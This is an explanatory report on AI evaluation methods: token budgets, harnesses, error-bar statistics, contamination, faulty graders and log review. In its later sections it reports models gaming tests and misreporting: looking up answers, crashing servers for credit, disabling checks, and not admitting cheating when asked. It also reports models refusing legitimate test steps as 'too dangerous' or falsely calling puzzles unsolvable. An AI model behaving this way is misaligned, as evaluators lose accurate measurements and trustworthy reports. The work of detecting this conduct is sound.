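UK AISI's cyber ranges provide some of the strongest evidence that a small token budget can hide an ability. OpenAI cites the institute's study of its ranges, which Linus Folkerts and colleagues carried out with Irregular. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and results were still rising at the highest budget. However, results at high budgets can rest on few runs. In AISI's April results for "The Last Ones", three of the older models had 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens but only five each beyond that.

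AISI's *More compute, more capability* offers a likely explanation. In cybersecurity and software engineering, agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled human longer. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. "The Last Ones" would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

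The effect is much less consistent outside cybersecurity. In the UK AISI paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five other benchmarks. They used the same simple harness for all tests and ran each task ten times per model. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether its answer was right. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above what published tests typically allow.

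| Benchmark | What it tests | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work in a command-line terminal | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
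| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
| HealthBench (Hard) | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the two largest gains varied widely between models. The gains in software were small, but they were measured from typical budgets that already allow millions of tokens. When AISI started from one million tokens instead, raising the budget to ten million improved results on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the small typical budget, perhaps because a model can check its code by running it but can't easily check its medical advice. The marking or the harness could also be responsible.

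A fixed budget can distort comparisons as well as hide abilities. UK AISI has tracked progress in cybersecurity with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The limit is meant to keep results comparable, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. But newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones, so the limit holds them back more. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours. The trend over the past year also became about 60% steeper.

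Keeping the low limit has a practical benefit. According to ITPro, UK AISI found that without it, models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate how long a task they could handle. The longest task in the institute's test took 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate appears to exceed the length of any task tested. Adding harder tasks would solve this problem better than keeping a limit that makes easy tasks difficult.

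### What the harness changes

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long attack soon exceeds that limit. One remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier steps with a summary. Compaction improved GPT-5.5's results on OpenAI's cyber ranges. McFadyen and colleagues had the model write a summary whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens. They used compaction in every run, so their results don't show how much it contributed.

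The harness also determines how many answers a model can submit. Letting models try again raised success on all five benchmarks in the UK AISI paper, by 6 to 17 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, trying again added 25 points when the harness reported whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it didn't. This kind of feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether a password works, but less so for a patient who wants medical advice.

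Counting the best of many answers can also exaggerate what an ordinary user would get. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 answers per run and counted a run as successful if any of them was right. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

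Two tests with the same total budget can give different results. When the researchers split the budget into ten shorter runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded, average success on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse than with one long run. A report that gives only the number of tokens therefore leaves out important information about how they were used.

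The choice of harness can also affect both scores and costs on other agent benchmarks. OpenAI cites Holistic Agent Leaderboard results in which switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, changed both on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research.

A more elaborate harness doesn't always improve a model's performance. METR's usual harnesses are ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, and Triframe, in which copies of the model suggest and rate possible actions before each step. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these with the developers' own coding tools. METR resampled the results many times to allow for chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% with GPT-5.

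Part of the reason may be that companies build these coding tools for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its run by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. The comparison covered only two models, and METR thought small changes to the coding tools might improve the results moderately. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that Codex, OpenAI's preferred baseline, will always get better performance from a model than a simple loop would.

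### METR's small set of harnesses

METR's approach is a compromise between one fixed setup and a custom setup for every model. METR keeps the tasks and scoring the same but chooses each model's harness from a short list, after trying the model on a small development set. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set, looks for cheating and checks whether the model had enough tokens.

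METR estimates how long a task a model can handle and calls the result the model's time horizon. The estimate comes from a curve that predicts the model's chance of success on a task from the time a human expert would need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take an expert two hours, not to how long the model works. Agents usually finish much faster than people.

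When the tasks change, old and new results may no longer be comparable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes one such change in January, when METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software. To deal with the problem, METR retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed. Comparing GPT-5's new figure with GPT-4's old one would therefore count part of the difference between the suites as progress in AI.

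METR also ran five models on the old tasks with both its old and its new software. Two, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software, probably because the old harness suited them. But on the new tasks, three models, including those two, got very similar results with either software. METR concluded that most of the changes came from the new tasks and from chance. It could not have known this if it had switched everything at once and published only the new scores.

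Old models can't always be retested, because developers withdraw them and some very old ones can't use a modern harness without major changes. Developers can also update a model without renaming it, so a comparison needs to identify the exact version tested. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", which the earlier one had failed to complete.

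A fixed suite also becomes too easy. By May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November it published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It also included tasks that require judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. METR's staff did not consider any of the models' evaluation designs useful.

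### What one success costs

A low success rate can make a dangerous ability look unimportant. Suppose an attempt to break into a network costs $50 and works 5% of the time. An attacker would need 20 attempts on average, for a total of $1,000, which many criminals could afford. An unlucky attacker would pay more, since there is a 36% chance that the first 20 attempts all fail. A 95% chance of at least one success would require 59 attempts and cost $2,950.

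This calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success and that the attacker can tell when one has worked. The first assumption is often wrong when testers average over many tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. In the example, a 5% average might mean that the model always breaks into one network in 20 and never into the others. The average cost per success would still be $1,000, but an attacker with one target would either succeed for $50 or never succeed.

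Irregular proposed cost per success as a measure of whether an attack is affordable. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), the two organisations divided the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, the cost per success fell and then rose as they allowed a larger token budget. It is high at small budgets because almost every attempt fails, and it rises again at large ones because the tester pays for long attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake.

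For example, an attempt might succeed 0.5% of the time with a $10 limit, 5% with a $50 limit and 10% with a $200 limit. If every attempt used its full budget, a success would cost $2,000, $1,000 and $2,000 respectively. The $50 limit gives the lowest cost per success, but the model succeeds twice as often with $200. A tester who used only the $50 limit would learn what a successful attack costs, but not the most the model can do.

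Such tests often cost little at first. With a limit of 50 million tokens, UK AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of its tasks needed between 10 million and 50 million tokens, so the larger budget was worth the money. But the total cost grows quickly with many tasks and repeated runs. AISI found that success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain cost about twice as much as the last.

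### When to compare and when to keep looking

Fixed conditions are right for tracking progress or comparing models, provided the budget is large enough. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over the same wide range of budgets and reporting the whole curve, which shows whether one model leads only when both have plenty of tokens. A company choosing a model for its own staff should test each one with the tools and spending limits the staff will have, since a score from a much larger budget won't help them.

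Decisions about dangerous capabilities require a serious attempt to find each model's best performance. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, which could move it across a safety threshold. Testers also have to decide which attackers to represent, because an amateur with a chatbot and a government with a large computing budget would not get the same results from one model. AISI therefore uses elicitation to represent attackers with different skills and resources.

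A tester can both compare models and estimate their best performance by first running every model with one shared harness, then improving the setup for those that score close to a threshold. The first stage shows which models do better under the same conditions, and the second shows how much the shared harness understated what the retested models can do. If the second stage raises scores a lot, the tester should look again at models that seemed safely below the threshold.

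To check whether elicitation has gone far enough, a tester can start by raising the budget until success stops increasing. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the success rate rose in the final doubling of the budget, up to its maximum, and divided that gain by 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2) to get the gain per tenfold increase. They treated anything below one percentage point per tenfold increase as weak growth. If success rose from 60% to 63% in the final doubling, the gain would be about ten points per tenfold increase, so success would still be rising steeply.

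Their threshold for continued growth is very low for tests of this size. The Terminal-Bench test ran each of 86 tasks five times per condition, which gave 430 runs per model in each condition. Two extra successes in the last doubling would have counted as continued growth. All six models passed the threshold, but a few lucky runs could account for some of those results, so a tester should check the size of the gain as well as whether it passed.

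A flat curve doesn't show that a model has reached its best performance either, because the harness may be limiting the model. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of unsolved runs ended because the model kept giving much the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens. A larger budget could not have helped those runs, but a harness that pushed the model to try another method might have.

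The tester should therefore also change the harness, the tools and the number of attempts, and read the failed runs for faults in the setup. METR did some of this when it compared Claude Code with ReAct. The results with Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at eight million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million. The estimate barely changed, which was good evidence that the token budget had not caused the result.

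A stronger experiment would give a second team the same model and tuning tasks and ask it to build a better setup independently. Both teams would then run their setups on tasks that neither had seen, first at the original budget and then at several times that budget. If neither the second team's setup nor the larger budget raised the score meaningfully, the first team could reasonably stop tuning. If either did, the first team's original score would be only a lower bound on the model's best performance. Even matching scores would not show that the model had reached its best performance, since both teams might have missed the same technique.

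Doing this for every model would be expensive. UK AISI is trying to reduce the cost by working out the smallest budget that gives an informative result and by predicting the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Until those methods are reliable, a tester that can't afford to keep raising the budget can still publish the curve, state the largest budget it used and say whether performance was still rising at that point.

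## How many test items and runs a claim needs

After settling the harness and the budget, testers must decide how many questions to ask and how often to repeat them. With too few questions or repeats, luck can make one of two equally good models look better. Suppose models A and B each answer the same 200 science questions once. A gets 124 right (62%) and B gets 114 right (57%), so A appears to lead by five points.

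### The margin on one score

The 200 questions are a sample of all the similar questions that someone could have written, and another sample would have given somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies standard statistical formulas to this problem. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on a sample and its score on an unlimited supply of such questions. If every answer is either right or wrong, it is

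$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the score and $n$ the number of questions. For A this gives $\sqrt{0.62\times0.38/200}$, or about 3.4 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of 6.7 points, so A's score on all such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 69%.

A tester needs four times as many questions to halve the margin. Setting questions aside for tuning the setup therefore widens the margin on the final test. A tester who follows the three-way split and reserves a quarter of the 200 questions for the final test has only 50 for it. If A scores 62% on those, the margin is about 13 points.

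The formula also becomes less accurate on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The errors are worst when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a model fails all 50 questions on a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the true score is certain. For the same result, the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 0% to about 7%. This matters for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a developer may want to cite a score of zero as evidence that a model is safe.

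### Items that share a source

The formula assumes that the questions are independent of each other. Often they aren't, because a test may ask five questions about one article or translate one question into ten languages. A model that misunderstands the article will probably get several of its questions wrong. Miller therefore adds a term for items from the same source, or cluster:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{SE^2+\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}}d_i\,d_j}$$

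Here $d_i$ is the score on item $i$ minus the model's average score. The sum covers every pair of items with the same source, and it grows when a model tends to get both items in a pair right or both wrong. If A's 200 questions came from 40 articles with five questions each, and results on questions from the same article had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would rise from 3.4 to 5.9 points. The test would be about as informative as one with 67 unrelated questions.

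The effect can be just as large on real tests. Using Anthropic's models, Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It added only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test, so testers have to calculate the correction for each test. In the rest of this example, the 200 questions are unrelated.

### Comparing two models on the same items

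If A and B had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap between them would be

$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}$$

or about 4.9 points. The 95% margin would be 9.6 points, nearly twice the gap.

But A and B answered the same questions, and models tend to find the same ones hard. That shared difficulty cancels out when the tester subtracts B's score from A's on each question. The paired formula takes account of this through the correlation $r$ between the two models' results:

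$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

With a correlation of 0.6, the standard error falls to about 3.1 points. This could happen if both models were right on 99 questions and both wrong on 61, while A alone was right on 25 and B alone on 15. The comparison then depends on the 40 questions where they differ. The 95% interval runs from B leading by one point to A leading by 11, so even with pairing, the test does not establish that A is better or that the models are equally good.

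Comparing more models creates more chances for a false result. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations, although each test had a 5% chance of a false result. In real data from six models and 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs appeared to differ, but only three still did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

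### More items or more runs

A tester can work out beforehand how many questions a comparison needs. For paired results, with one answer per question,

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest gap the tester wants to detect and $V$ is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on a question. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false result at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size $\delta$ if it exists.

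In the example, $V$ is about 0.19, so detecting a gap of five points takes about 600 questions. Without pairing, it would take about 1,500 per model. An evaluator who holds back only a quarter of the questions for the final test would need 2,400 in total. With about 300 final questions, a measured lead of five points would be just large enough to count as established, but a real lead of that size would reach that threshold only about half the time.

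Another option is to ask the same questions again, since averaging several runs removes some of the luck. Miller separates the two sources of variance in a score:

$$SE^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\overline{\sigma^2}/K}{n}$$

$\mathrm{Var}(x)$ reflects how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average variance between runs on the same question, and $K$ is the number of runs. More runs reduce only the part due to variance between runs. Suppose that part makes up a quarter of the variance for both models. Five runs would reduce the standard error of A's score from 3.4 to 3.1 points, and no number of runs could bring it below 3.0. A tester who counted the five runs as 1,000 separate questions would report 1.5 points, which is far too low.

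Repeating the test helps a paired comparison more than it helps a single model's score. Pairing has already removed most of the variance due to difficulty, so random variation between runs makes up more of what is left. Five runs of each model would cut the standard error of the gap from 3.1 to 2.2 points. If the averages stayed at 62% and 57%, A's lead would then be just statistically significant. But if the tester can get new questions, adding them takes fewer answers than repeating runs. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap requires either 600 questions asked once or about 300 asked five times, which is 1,500 answers per model. Repeated runs make more sense when each new item is expensive to build, as with a cyber range.

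Repeated runs are still necessary when a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words, is zero. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses ten times each on 500 software tasks. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and substantial differences remained at zero temperature. Two runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one case, a small difference in wording led the model to search a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other, and only the second run solved the task.

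They calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each system, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These numbers account only for random variation between runs on those 500 tasks, not for the possibility that another 500 tasks would have favoured the other system.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

A tester might be estimating either benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, or generalised accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions like them. These terms come from NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the companion to NIST's draft guide.

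The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy can change a conclusion. With five runs of A and B, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 1.1 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.2 for generalised accuracy. A would clearly lead on these 200 questions, but the evidence that it leads on such questions in general would be barely sufficient. Most readers of a score want to know about such questions in general, so they need the larger standard error.

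The report recommends a method that other sciences already use, the generalised linear mixed model (GLMM). Instead of only averaging scores, a GLMM estimates how capable each model is and how hard each question is at the same time. A simple version, adapted from one in Hardy, Azam and colleagues' *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), is

$$\log\frac{p_{im}}{1-p_{im}}=\beta_0+u_m+u_i+u_{im}$$

Here $p_{im}$ is the chance that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly. The left side converts that chance into log-odds, which keeps the predictions between 0% and 100%. On the right, $\beta_0$ is a starting level, $u_m$ is the model's ability, $u_i$ is how easy the question is, and $u_{im}$ allows a model to be unusually good or bad at a particular question. "Mixed" means that the equation combines fixed quantities, such as $\beta_0$, with quantities treated as random draws from a bell curve, such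 as $u_i$. If models A and B had a 62% and a 57% chance on a typical question, their chances on a question harder by one unit of log-odds would be about 38% and 33%.

The NIST researchers applied the method to 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, compares three ways of calculating the margins. For benchmark accuracy, the simple formula gave margins too wide. For generalised accuracy, its margins were valid, but using several runs per question gave narrower ones, and the GLMM gave the narrowest.

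The GLMM also showed that chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with how hard the questions were for them. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. Compared with the argument problems, results on the table problems varied less between runs of the same problem but more between problems, which the averages alone don't show.

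The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed. NIST notes that some of these assumptions can be checked against the data. Testers should do so before relying on a narrower margin, especially with only 50 questions.

Even a well-estimated margin of error covers only the kinds of variation included in the statistical model. Hardy and colleagues included variation between harnesses in their analysis of nearly 30,000 runs from nine agent benchmarks. They measured reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking reflects only lasting differences. Rankings of particular models in particular harnesses had a reliability of at least 0.93 on every benchmark, but rankings of the models themselves had a reliability between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, because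 more tasks provide no information about how the models would rank in other harnesses. A tester who wants to rank the models themselves may therefore learn more by adding a second harness than by adding a thousand tasks.

### Average success and consistency

A's 62% could mean that it always answers the same 124 questions correctly, or that it has a 62% chance of getting each question right. In the second case, it would get a given question right five times in a row only 9% of the time.

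The Princeton researchers who commented on NIST's draft guide measure this difference. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define outcome consistency as

$$C=\frac{4}{T}\sum_t\left(q_t-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $q_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent completed task $t$. A task counts as 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and as 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first version of A would score 1 and the second about 0.06. With only five runs per task, however, chance would raise the second figure to about 0.25 on average, so testers should compare consistency scores only if they come from the same number of runs.

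The published study covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. All of them had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. Overall reliability, which also includes coping with changed conditions and predicting failure, improved moderately on a customer service test and hardly at all on GAIA, a test of general assistants. The study used only these two tests, with one harness for each, and the customer service test had only 26 tasks after the researchers excluded faulty ones. These results are enough to support the broad finding but not a close ranking of models.

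Bjarnason and colleagues found that one coding model, given five attempts at each task, solved 53% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% all five times. It solved 34% on an average attempt. A company that wants to leave the model unsupervised should look at the share of tasks it solved all five times.

### What small evaluators can afford

Running 600 long agent tasks costs much more than asking 600 short questions. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of running nine models once on nine agent benchmarks at about $40,000, and running them eight times at about $320,000. The article warns that academics, government institutes and journalists are already running out of money for such tests, which leaves more of the testing to the companies that build the models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) also reports short access periods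 and usage limits, which make large tests harder still.

The Princeton group still wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement. Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge the cost but consider it necessary, because decisions based on noise are expensive too. Hardy and colleagues think testers can often spend less by spreading their tasks more widely. They estimate that about 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would rank models with a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. That estimate applies to ranking models across many kinds of work. They found the scores themselves less reliable than the rankings, so the cheaper design may not be good enough for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

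Shorter tests work better for simple questions than for agents. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that researchers have cut the computing needed for some question benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking. For agent benchmarks, the reduction is at most a factor of 3.5. The International Network leaves open whether versions of a test that need less computing count as good practice.

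The number of runs needed depends on the claim, so a fixed minimum would be a poor standard. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, detecting a model upgrade took about 21 runs of each version, while telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113. A standard could instead require evaluators to state the smallest gap their test could reliably detect. With 50 paired questions like those in the example, that gap would be about 17 points, so the test could detect a large jump between model generations but could not rank close competitors.

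An evaluator with little money can find a dangerous ability more easily than it can rule one out. One genuine success shows that a model can do something dangerous, but 50 failures are still consistent with a success rate of several per cent.

Larger evaluators could help by publishing the result for every question and run, not just the total. A paired margin depends on which questions each model got right, so nobody can calculate it from two totals. With the full results for A, a small group could test B on the same 200 questions in the same setup and make the paired comparison without paying to run A again.

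## Whether a score means what it seems to mean

More questions and more runs reduce the effect of luck, but they can't correct a fault that affects every run. A model's score will still be too high if it can find the answers online, or too low if the scoring software rejects correct answers. The extra data also narrows the error bars, which makes the wrong score look more trustworthy.

### Known answers and broken tasks

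Contamination can come from training data, but it can also happen during a test, when an agent with web access looks up the answers. CAISI searched its old logs for such cases. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that models looked up walkthroughs for hacking puzzles and newer versions of the code they had to repair. Models succeeded this way in at least 0.3% of the logs for Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and at least 0.1% of those for SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software.

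OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible, and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the centre now runs coding tests offline. In cyber tests, it restricts internet access to installing software packages and visiting approved sites. Real attackers have the whole internet, so a restricted test may understate what they could do. CAISI also discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify a setting, so CAISI learned of the difference only from the other evaluators' published logs.

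Broken tasks often lower scores. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, where an agent serves simulated airline customers and must follow the airline's policy. In nine tasks, the official answer was inconsistent with the policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database or the grading.

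When the researchers removed these tasks, the average share of tasks that models completed five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that models did this on fewer than 2% of the flawed tasks, so half of the benchmark provided almost no information about their ability. But the researchers started with tasks that nearly every model failed, so they were more likely to find errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them. The International Network advises evaluators to inspect test items by hand where possible, which could catch both kinds of error.

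### Refusals, wrong settings and faulty graders

A model can also fail a capability test because it refuses to do the task. Some models decline openly, while others stop trying without explanation, which a tester can easily mistake for a lack of ability. OpenAI wants reports to state how many samples were affected by refusals. The tester can then rerun those tasks with a clearer prompt or with safeguards off.

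Sometimes the tester isn't running the system it meant to test. METR therefore begins by setting up access to a new model and learning how it behaves, and for an open-weight model it also has to find a company that runs the model correctly. Testers of safeguards face the same problem. UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But OpenAI says in its report on the model that the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify the final safeguards.

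Even if the model and the task are fine, the grader may be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Language models that mark answers can be biased towards longer answers, and sometimes towards their own answers or those of similar models. Testers can look for these biases with the human-marked sample that the International Network recommends. A grader can also apply its rule correctly and still be too lenient. In another study that Kirgis and colleagues cite, the software's maintainers would have rejected half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the automated checks.

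### Credit for shortcuts

Reward hacking means gaining credit through a shortcut instead of doing the work the test is meant to measure. In one of CAISI's cyber benchmarks, models are supposed to exploit a particular known weakness in a server. Some models crashed the server with a generic attack instead, and the scoring software counted this as a success. This happened in at least 4.8% of the logs. On SWE-bench Verified, models sometimes disabled the checks that would have shown their code was wrong.

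Whether something is a shortcut depends on the rules, and CAISI found that its own rules were unclear. It had told models not to look up further details of a weakness, but it thought they could reasonably download and inspect the software's source code, as a human researcher would. If one model obeys an ambiguous rule and another ignores it, the test partly measures obedience. CAISI rewrote the rules to allow the download and to state that an attempt fails if the model causes the damage without using the weakness being tested.

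UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in cyber tests at least some of the time. It counted actions that broke a task's rules or went outside its scope. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, one of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That rate is not comparable with CAISI's percentages, because UK AISI counted attempts and CAISI counted successes. A failed attempt does not inflate the score, but it is still evidence of how the model behaves. UK AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and suspects that how developers train a model matters more.

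### How testers review logs

Testers found most of these faults by reading logs. A log records what an agent received and did, as well as its written reasoning if the developer shares it. Logs of long runs can contain millions of tokens, so testers increasingly use language models to search them. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), who include staff of UK AISI, CAISI and METR, set out a common procedure in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*.

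Their example starts with unexpectedly low scores on hacking puzzles. The researchers first defined their purpose as finding out whether the test had worked, then put the complete logs into a database. They read some low-scoring runs and saw agents call necessary steps "too dangerous" or stop halfway, so they narrowed the question to whether refusals had lowered the scores.

A search for words such as "sorry" found some refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. The researchers therefore built a scanner, a language model instructed to sort each run into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. They compared its labels with a person's before using the results to count refusals by model. In doing so, they found that some models had given up and claimed the puzzle was unsolvable, so they added this to their definition of an indirect refusal.

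Two numbers describe how well a scanner works. Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged runs that really contain the behaviour, and recall, $R$, is the share of runs with the behaviour that the scanner flags. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The refusal scanner scored 0.998 out of 1, but refusals are fairly easy to recognise. Rare behaviour is harder to detect. Suppose 10 runs out of 1,000 contain cheating, and a scanner catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the honest runs. It would flag about 59 runs, so its precision would be 15% and its F1 score only 0.26. It would still be useful, because a person can read 59 logs much more easily than 1,000.

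CAISI began with "overzealous" reviewer models for a similar reason, since people can remove false alarms but can't check a run that no model flagged. The reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution to each task. CAISI also combines the verdicts of several models, which reduces the effect of one model's mistakes.

Kirgis and colleagues advise testers to check whether a model takes shortcuts mainly in successful or failed runs. If nearly all the shortcuts are in failed runs, they have not inflated the score much. Testers can also find problems in the logs that they would miss by looking only at the score. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well on the corrected airline benchmark, but simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy about four times as often.

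### Whether the checks rescue the score

Supporters of these checks can point to METR's test of GPT-5.4, where the model's successes at first implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of those successes came from reward hacking, and without them the estimate fell to about 6 hours. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual reading to flag suspicious runs, and several people then check the flagged runs and decide the scores.

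The same approach failed with a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness, and the result depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
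| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

When a model cheats on a task, evaluators can't tell from that run whether it could have solved the task honestly. Scoring the run as either a failure or a success therefore means assuming an answer. Leaving the run out avoids this, but here it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three resulting numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

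METR could have closed the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, but that would have added time to its normal procedure, which already takes at least one to two weeks. A capable model might also find new loopholes.

Reviewers can miss cheating too. When UK AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention it in their reasoning either. The institute manually reviews logs for all the capability results it publishes and knows of no successful cheating in them, but it would not know about any cheating its reviewers missed. Detecting cheating may also get harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than UK AISI expected.

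Kirgis and colleagues argue that how a model succeeds matters, because a benchmark has to predict what will happen in practice. Some people object that a success is a success, however the model achieved it. The objection has some force in a hacking test, because a criminal doesn't care whether the tester planned the route. But a shortcut through the tester's own scoring software won't exist in a bank's network. A tester can therefore count a run that used a shortcut as a success only if a real user would have the same shortcut.

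Reading logs is often a better use of money than the extra tasks or runs that others would prefer. More runs of the airline benchmark, for example, would have repeated the same 25 faulty tasks.

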